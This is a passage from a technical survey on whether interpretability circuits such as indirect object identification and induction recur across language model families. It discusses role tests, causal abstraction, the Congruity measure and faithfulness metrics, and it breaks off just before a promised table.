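2. They altered the input to layer 17's state at one token at a time. Only the token after B mattered, with drops of 9 to 17 points.
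3. They altered what the convolution received from A and from B. Either change lowered B's logit by at least 8 points.

A single Mamba layer performs the functions of two kinds of transformer head. Its convolution combines tokens A and B, as a previous token head does, and its state holds the pair until A returns, much as an induction head uses the earlier record. Mamba combines the pair one token later than the transformer does, at the token after B rather than at B.

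The same delay appears in IOI, where Wang, Ge and colleagues saw names enter Mamba's state one token late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found this in a larger model with 370 million parameters. They traced the delay to the convolution in layer 39 of 48, and could replace one output name with another by changing that layer's representations. They describe their account of the circuit as partial. They also used an automatic search to find a wider circuit, but such searches don't assign roles to the parts they find.

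Wang, Ge and colleagues call the two induction circuits structurally analogous. The analogy is between roles, since the parts are of different kinds, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured the similarity quantitatively. They also couldn't have used all of the Pythia tests, because an induction score measures where a head attends and a convolution has no attention pattern. A role can be tested in the same way in both models only if it is defined by its effects.

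Even then, whether a circuit counts as replicated can depend on where the researcher intervenes. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models to recall the value paired with a key, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They corrupted the key's first appearance, then restored the activations entering the second layer at one position. In all but the smallest transformers, restoring them at the value brought the probability of the right answer back to almost 100%, a sign of induction. In the largest Mamba model, doing the same brought it back to only 5%, while restoring the activations at the final key brought it back to 90%, its normal level. Mamba seemed to retrieve the answer directly, in a single layer.

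Arora and colleagues then intervened inside the layer and found that Mamba does perform induction after all, using the short convolution to associate each key with its value. It couldn't learn the task without the convolution. On a second task, where keys and values don't have to be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's. A researcher who had intervened only at the layer boundaries would have reported a failed replication.

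### How well the published roles hold up

A functional match is only as reliable as the roles assigned to the components. Haklay and colleagues tested such roles while evaluating an AI agent for circuit analysis. They gave the agent the components from six published analyses, including those of IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could examine attention patterns, patch activations and convert a component's output into token predictions. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

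The agent did fairly well, but some of the disagreements pointed to problems with the published roles. In Pythia-160M, the published role of head 2.6 is to attend to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

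Head 2.6 might still attend to the previous token more reliably on IOI sentences than on ordinary text. But it is the only previous token head in the Pythia-160M circuit, so if the label is wrong, the circuit has no head in that role. The error would not have shown up in any of the three path patching ratios, because none of them measures the inputs to the induction heads.

The published account of entity tracking in LLaMA-7B has a similar problem. The task is to say which object is in a given box, and the account describes 40 heads as "value fetchers" that attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues ran each head on 500 examples. They report that 28 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%. Some of these heads may still help as a group. However, finding 40 such heads in another model would be weak evidence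 of replication if most of the originals only loosely fit the description.

The agent's successes are also hard to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the classes of heads with most of their layer and head numbers. It didn't recognise the entity tracking study, but guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example. To test whether the agent used its evidence, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it can't have relied on memory alone. Below that level, performance barely changed, which could mean either that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

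The same objection applies to human researchers. Anyone looking for the IOI circuit in a new model already knows the few roles to expect, and is therefore likely to give an ambiguous head a familiar label.

To avoid relying on published labels, Haklay and colleagues propose a test based on interchanging heads. If two heads in a model do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what the heads write (OV), and define the distance between the heads as

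$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. They then calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to others in their group than to heads outside it. The published IOI groups scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia-160M, against −0.28 and −0.24 for random groups. The published roles therefore reflect something real in both models.

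The agreement is weaker on a finer comparison. In GPT-2 small, AI-generated groupings that scored higher on the swap test also tended to agree more closely with the published groups, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03. Either some of the Pythia labels are wrong or the swap test misses something in that model, and the data are not enough to tell which.

Two heads that do nothing on the chosen prompts would pass the swap test, because swapping them changes nothing. The test also can't directly compare heads from different models. Each model encodes information differently in the residual stream, so a transplanted head would probably fail even if its role were identical. For a replication, the swap test is best used inside each model, to check that heads with the same label belong together before comparing labels across models.

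### What a role test needs

An attention pattern alone does not establish a head's role. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes "gather" heads, which condense a stretch of text into one token, and "aggregate" heads, which retrieve those summaries. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) identified heads of both kinds and zeroed their outputs. Removing the aggregate heads made the model's predictions worse, but removing the gather heads did not. A test that looked only at attention would have counted both roles as found.

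The effect also needs to be compared with a baseline, because intervening on almost any set of heads changes something. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examined heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. On one measure, intervening on these heads had only a marginally larger effect than intervening on random heads. On another, which used all the next-token probabilities, the difference was significant. Whether such heads count as recurring in another model could therefore depend on the measure, so researchers should choose the measure before they look at the target model. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) includes a random-head comparison in its study of Llama, Qwen and Yi models, and reports that a small share of heads supports each reasoning function in all three families. This finding concerns how the functions are organised, and showing that a particular circuit matches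 would require more specific roles.

Showing that a head matters more than random heads doesn't show what it contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, adds a harder test, which is whether moving a head's activation into a different prompt also moves the content it supposedly represents. In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found five heads that mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation within the same prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage, and the selected heads' outputs contained readable information about the task. By the usual standards, the leading head seems to represent the requested operation.

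Quirke then copied the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Quirke ran tests of this kind on selected heads in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and none transferred an operation cleanly. The method worked in some settings where Quirke knew that a transferable state existed, but those settings differed from the main experiments, so the failures don't prove that the models lack such a state.

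This test can be more precise for IOI because the roles imply specific effects. If an S-inhibition head passes on the position of the repeated name, replacing its output with its output from a sentence that repeats the name in the other position should change the answer. A replication could repeat the original study's test of the position and name signals in the target model and compare the signs and relative sizes of the two effects. If the name signal dominated there, rather than the position signal as in GPT-2 small, the heads in the two models would have the same label and place in the algorithm but send different information.

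The researcher should also fix the cut-offs using the source model, name the kinds of text on which the role must hold, and report how many heads outside the circuit pass the same test. To reduce bias toward familiar labels, whoever assigns the roles could work from experimental results that include some unrelated heads, without knowing which heads are in the circuit. An AI agent needs a further check because it may already know the published circuit. A simple check is to give it shuffled results. If it still reports name movers, the label didn't come from the experiment.

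## The view that the algorithm must match

Researchers who report that a circuit recurs in another model usually mean that the second model solves the task in the same way as the first. Under the algorithmic standard, they test that claim directly by checking whether one description of the procedure fits both models.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether two models use the same algorithm. They can write an algorithm down and check each model against it, or they can compare the models without saying what the algorithm is.

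### Checking a model against a written algorithm

The first method comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple procedure accurately summarises a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out this theory formally. The researcher writes the simple procedure as a few variables, picks the activations that supposedly hold each variable, and makes the same change in the procedure and the network.

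For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where the input is two pairs of items and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes $L$, whether the first two items match, and $R$, whether the last two match, then answers true if $L$ and $R$ are equal.

1. The base input is A A B C. $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is false.
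2. The source input is D E F F. $L$ is false and $R$ is true, so the answer is again false.
3. The researcher puts the source's $L$ into the base computation. $L$ and $R$ are now both false, so the algorithm answers true.
4. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold $L$ from the network's source run into its base run, and checks whether the network also answers true.

Neither input gives "true" by itself. If the network does so after the swap, the copied activations probably carry something like $L$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

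$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network}(b_i, s_i) = \text{algorithm}(b_i, s_i)\right]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs of swap $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes IIA as a graded measure, so a partial match gets an intermediate score. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still fail on the swaps, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows with a small example.

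A variable is often spread over many neurons. The same paper therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back. The researcher uses gradient descent to look for the rotation that makes the network agree with the algorithm most often, then measures IIA on new inputs.

To test a replication, a researcher would run this search in both models with the same algorithm. But the search can succeed too easily. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for IOI with one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear map, itself a small neural network. With this map, IIA reached 100% in Pythia models that still had random weights, at every size they tried from 31 to 410 million parameters.

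A random network has no algorithm for IOI. But its hidden state still contains the whole prompt, so a powerful enough map can compute the variable from it and produce a state that makes the network give the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

Linear maps did better, coming close to perfect IIA in the 410-million-parameter model only once training was complete. So a linear test can tell a trained model from an untrained one, but it assumes that models store variables linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the test can also mislead, because some linear maps link causally unrelated features into what looks like a single variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Anyone who uses IIA to claim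 a match across families should at least use the same kind of map in both models and report the score for an untrained copy of each.

### When several algorithms pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues raised a more general objection by asking whether the field's usual tests ever single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility.

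One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first worked from the network to the algorithm. They tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 different assignments of logical operations on average. They then worked from the algorithm to the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each candidate.

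As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions.

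Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because many rival explanations are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network turns one of the two simplest explanations into the other.

If hundreds of algorithms fit each of two models, finding one that fits both is easy and gives little evidence that the models work the same way. Finding a different algorithm in each gives little evidence that they work differently, because two researchers could get different algorithms from the same network. Sharing an algorithm also isn't transitive, since models A and B might share one and B and C another, while A and C have none in common.

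It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. The evidence from larger models mostly concerns rival circuits, not rival algorithms, and it is mixed:

- Bayat Makou and colleagues take their interchangeable circuits as a sign that the problem persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.
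- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found alternative circuits, but they were not functionally interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The last result is a reason to run replications on prompts that both models answer confidently.

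One response is to accept that more than one algorithm may fit the evidence. An algorithm that correctly predicts how a model will respond to interventions is useful even if another algorithm makes the same predictions. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to control a particular model, but it helps less with a replication, where the claim is that two models have something in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

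### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Another response is that two models can be compared without first settling which algorithm either one uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning all the models that each interpretation correctly describes. A single model may fit many interpretations, but equivalence depends on all the models that fit each one.

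Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva take samples. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. For each model, the researcher finds components that don't affect the task and ablates some of them. The result is a variant that should still do the task in the same way. The researcher makes several variants of each model.
2. The researcher runs two variants of the first model and one of the second on the same inputs, and records their hidden representations.
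3. The researcher measures how well a linear map can turn one variant's representations into another's, and does the same in reverse. The larger of the two errors is the distance between the variants.
4. If the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model's variant, the comparison scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
5. The researcher repeats this with the models' places exchanged, and then over many samples.

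Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the average scores for the two directions. Then

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each average is about a half and Congruity is 1. If variants are always closest to others from their own model, both averages are 1 and Congruity is 0.

The formula can give a high score to two sets of variants that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of a wide cloud of the second model's variants. The first model's variants are always closest to each other, so $p_1$ is 1. The second model's variants may all be closer to the cluster than to one another, so $p_2$ is 0 and congruity is 1. A high score is therefore convincing only if both averages are near a half, so researchers should report them separately.

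Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then made 100 variants of it with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. To keep the algorithm the same in every variant, they used a form of interchange intervention training, a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) that trains a network to respond to swaps as the algorithm would.

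All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so behaviour alone could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The score therefore reflected both the difference between sorting and counting and the smaller differences among sorting algorithms.

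The theory gives less support than the experiment. Sun and Toneva derive a lower bound that is meant to show that models with very different representations must have different interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \geq \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' representations. The $\delta$ terms bound the error in translating linearly between each model's layers and its output, and $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the two models' outputs. The denominator depends on how sharply representations change when the circuit changes. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never more than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The right-hand side is therefore never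 positive, and the bound rules nothing out because distances are never negative. The case for reading a low score as a difference in algorithm therefore depends on the calibration.

### Whether GPT-2 and Pythia solve IOI in the same way

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by ablating heads outside its published circuit, and compared the variants' representations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. The between-family score means that a variant was closer to another variant of its own model than to a variant of the other model in about 94% of comparisons. The within-family scores correspond to about 64% and 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

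On this evidence, the two families solve IOI differently. Yet the Pythia circuit that Tigges and colleagues worked out has the same three steps as GPT-2's. Sun and Toneva cite that study as evidence that the Pythia circuit is different, and they use the split between the families as the ground truth for judging Congruity. Tigges and colleagues warn that their results may not hold outside Pythia.

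The two readings describe the algorithm in different amounts of detail:

| Description of the algorithm | Do GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M match? |
|---|---|
| Output the name that occurs only once | Yes, like any model that solves IOI |
| Detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other | Yes |
| Do the same, and also lower the score of a name that the model already predicts | Yes |
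| Do the same, and also lower the score of the *wrong* name | No, only Pythia does this |

The last row describes a real difference in procedure. Unlike Pythia's name movers, its copy suppression heads don't rely on the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so they are almost a second, parallel solution.

Someone who only wants to know whether the three steps recur can fairly say that they do, but someone who wants to predict what each part of the procedure contributes should say that the algorithms differ. Any claim that two algorithms match therefore has to specify the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if two models count as equivalent whenever they match at *some* level, then any two models with the same outputs are equivalent, because each can be described as a single step from prompt to answer.

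In Congruity, the choice of variants determines how detailed the comparison is. The IOI comparison was detailed because its variants ablated only heads outside the circuit, which preserves everything the circuit's own heads do. Testing only for the three steps would also require variants that change other details, such as versions of Pythia without the copy suppression heads.

Even as a detailed comparison, the score of 0.13 is hard to attribute to IOI. In the calibration, variants of one algorithm had different architectures and separately trained weights, but in the IOI experiment, all the variants of a model shared its weights, so they were likely to resemble each other whatever algorithm they used. The high scores within families show that shared weights don't fully determine the result, but models in a family also share training data and a tokenizer. No two models from different families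 were known to use the same algorithm, so it's unclear what score such a pair would get.

The representations also contain much more than the IOI computation, including information about the sentence's grammar and topic. In another of Sun and Toneva's experiments, GPT-2's next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its own identification of parts of speech. That score, which they used as a baseline, suggests that two different tasks can look fairly congruent when the same model performs both.

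Congruity also requires a reliable list of unimportant components in each model. Sun and Toneva took theirs from published IOI circuits, which a new target model won't have. They point out that a full circuit isn't necessary, because patching can identify components that have no effect when removed individually. But if two heads each compensate when the other is removed, both may appear unimportant in that test, even though removing them together could change how the model does the task.

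The other assumption is that a linear map is the right way to compare representations. If two models carried out the same steps but one encoded the names non-linearly, Congruity could indicate different algorithms when only the encoding differed. More flexible maps would reduce that risk but could make unrelated models look alike, much as they do with IIA.

Two controls would make the IOI result easier to interpret. The first is to run the same variants on sentences unrelated to indirect objects. If GPT-2 and Pythia score about 0.13 there too, the gap reflects general differences between the families. The second is to use interchange intervention training to make a GPT-2 model and a Pythia model implement the same IOI algorithm, then check whether their Congruity rises well above 0.13.

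## How faithful and complete the circuit must be in the target model

Before comparing circuits in two models, researchers need some evidence that each circuit explains its own model's behaviour. If the target circuit explains only a fifth of the model's behaviour on the task, a match in wiring, roles or algorithm applies only to that fifth. A replication therefore needs a standard for how much the target circuit must explain, and a way to measure it.

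### The criteria from the IOI study

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit in GPT-2 small by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be the average after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit $C$. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

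For completeness, the circuit and the model must also behave alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. When $K$ is empty this is the faithfulness gap again, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

For minimality, every head $v$ must make a difference in at least some circumstances. There must be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

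$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The incompleteness score was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which added nodes to the removed set $K$ one at a time to maximize the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09. After removing such a set, the model and the circuit differ by almost as much as the full model's logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's.

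"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. It was less complete when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, although the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. Anyone who looks for the smallest faithful circuit in a target model could easily stop at something like the naive circuit and conclude that the target has no backup heads.

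### A faithful circuit with a head missing

Suppose a model has two name movers, A and B, and the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A researcher finds only A. A circuit with only A gives a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful.

If the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, which is the worst possible. Adding B to the circuit lowers the incompleteness score to 0. Both heads then pass the minimality test, because once B is gone, removing A lowers the circuit's score from 3 to 0, and the same is true with A and B swapped.

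The target's circuit should include backup heads only if the target has them. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small developed them because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. If that's right, a model trained without dropout might have no backup heads, and a circuit without them could be complete. But a circuit without backup heads can be faithful whether or not the model has them, so a claim that the model has none needs a completeness test.

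### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat redundancy as one of three ways in which a component can combine its inputs:

- In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are intact.
- In an OR gate, one intact input is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution.

Their toy example has six edges. $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed $B_1$ through an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed $B_2$ through an OR gate, and $C$ adds $B_1$ and $B_2$. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs both AND edges but only one of the OR edges. To destroy the behaviour by deleting edges from the model, a researcher has to delete both OR edges but only one of the AND edges. Each set also includes the two edges into $C$, so both have five edges, but they differ in which AND and OR edges they contain.

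Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model does as much damage as possible. Wang and colleagues define completeness differently. A circuit that lacks one AND edge can pass the removal test but fail Wang and colleagues' criterion with $K$ empty, because it can't do the task by itself. A report that the target's circuit is complete should therefore specify which definition it uses.

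Most automatic searches copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which misses redundant parts. When either of two edges is enough on its own (an OR gate), a greedy search such as ACDC drops the first edge it tests because the other compensates, then keeps the second because nothing is left to compensate for it. The search order therefore determines which edge stays in the circuit. Methods that estimate effects from gradients tend to miss both edges.

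Chen and colleagues address this by searching in both directions. They label an edge AND if only the usual direction finds it, OR if only the reverse direction does, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

The combined search was tested on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including IOI, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, but removing them did more damage. They also varied less from run to run. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits found with ACDC, those from the ordinary search differed from one another by about 22 more edges, on average, than those from the combined search. The gap was about 90 edges with a method that learns which edges to keep. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly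 always came from components with the same role, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from components with different roles.

Some of the low overlap between repeated extractions from one model may therefore come from redundancy. Redundancy could also lower the overlap between circuits from different model families. If induction heads and duplicate token heads feed an OR gate in both models, an ordinary search might keep the induction edge in one and the duplicate token edge in the other, making the circuits look different even though the models are alike.

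### The formula can change the verdict

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a share of the full model's score, but they calculate the share in two ways:

$$\text{plain} = \frac{m(C)}{m(M)} \qquad\qquad \text{normalised} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when everything is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.2 and the fully ablated model −1.0. The plain ratio is 2.2/3.0, or 73%. The normalised ratio, which subtracts $m(\varnothing)$ from both scores, is 3.2/4.0, or 80%. With a threshold of 80%, the circuit passes only under the normalised ratio.

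If the fully ablated model scored +1.0 instead, the normalised ratio would be 1.2/2.0, or 60%. A model with all its components ablated may still give one answer a higher score, for reasons that have little to do with the circuit, and this bias can differ between model families. One circuit can therefore meet a threshold for the normalised ratio while another with the same plain ratio misses it.

The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate the second figure, because their ratios have denominators close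 to zero.

### The ablation method can change it more

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness test:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
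- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit. Its published score of 87% came from mean-ablating components at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version fits the original hypothesis best. Substituting values from a single corrupted prompt generally gave lower scores than substituting means, and ablating at every position lowered them further. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score.

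The circuit's score also varied widely around the average. On some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit can average 100% by overshooting on half the prompts and failing on the rest, so a replication should report the spread as well as the average.

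The ablation method can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so that researchers know how the model works. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and by that test the edge isn't part of the circuit. If the value is replaced with zero instead, the position information is lost, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

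A replication should therefore retest the source model with the same method it uses on the target, rather than compare the target's score with a published 87%. This may not remove the problem entirely, because some models may depend more than others on the constant output that zero ablation deletes. Source-level evaluation can inflate the result in both models, and the choice of counterfactual prompts also affects it.

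### Scores far from 1

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) gives an example of how poorly faithfulness can transfer between model families. It studies garden path sentences, which suggest one reading and then turn out to have another. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, the politician signed the bill, but if it is followed by "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. The circuit nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The paper uses the normalised formula.

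| Example of sentence type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| The guitarist knew the song | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference was about three and a half times as large as the full model's, when both are measured relative to the fully ablated model's. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the other reading. When they included features with smaller effects, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

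A rule that required a score of at least 0.8 would accept the Pythia circuit, at 3.48, and reject the Gemma one, at 0.23, although the Pythia score is much further from 1. A sensible rule has to limit the error in both directions, for example by requiring a score between 0.8 and 1.2.

The two models' scores are also harder to compare because the circuits include different early layers in full. Hanna and Mueller counted every feature in these layers as part of the circuit, whatever its effect, because many of them only detect particular words. They did this for the embedding and layer 0 in Pythia and for layers 0 to 2 in Gemma, which is a reasonable choice for each model.

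A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. The full model scores exactly 1 by definition, so a researcher who keeps adding components will eventually meet any threshold. Reaching a score close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. A curve of faithfulness against size, drawn for both models, would be more useful than the score or the size alone.

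### Testing circuits against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. They devised statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from programs compiled with Tracr. The others were the IOI circuit and circuits for induction, completing Python documentation, and "greater-than", the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

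There were three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** when the circuit is removed, what remains should produce scores unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no edge that matters as little as an edge from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
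|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing these tests isn't always a serious fault. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, while one that scored far above the model on some prompts and far below it on others could pass. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it would count both of two redundant edges as unnecessary, and a circuit could fail because it includes the backups that completeness requires. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and half of the greater-than circuit's, without much loss of faithfulness, and redundancy may explain part of this. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a circuit passes the equivalence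 and independence tests when the data show no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

The more flexible tests compare the candidate with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random input-to-output paths until it reaches a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the published circuits reflect real structure in the model, since even a random circuit of that size can easily miss an important edge.

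The damage caused by removing a circuit turned out to be a poor test of it. When the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model. This did not happen under zero ablation. A replication that relies on removal could therefore find a large effect that has more to do with the corrupted prompts than with the circuit.

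The IOI circuit fails all three strict tests in the model where Wang and colleagues found it. Requiring the circuit in the target model to pass them would hold the replication to a higher standard than the original.

### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

Even a circuit that beats random ones may consist of parts the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam. Their five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

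For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components that mattered most as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the nodes. They ranked the nodes with EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients averaged over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, and RelP, which changes the rules for calculating the gradients.

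They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of nodes of each type:

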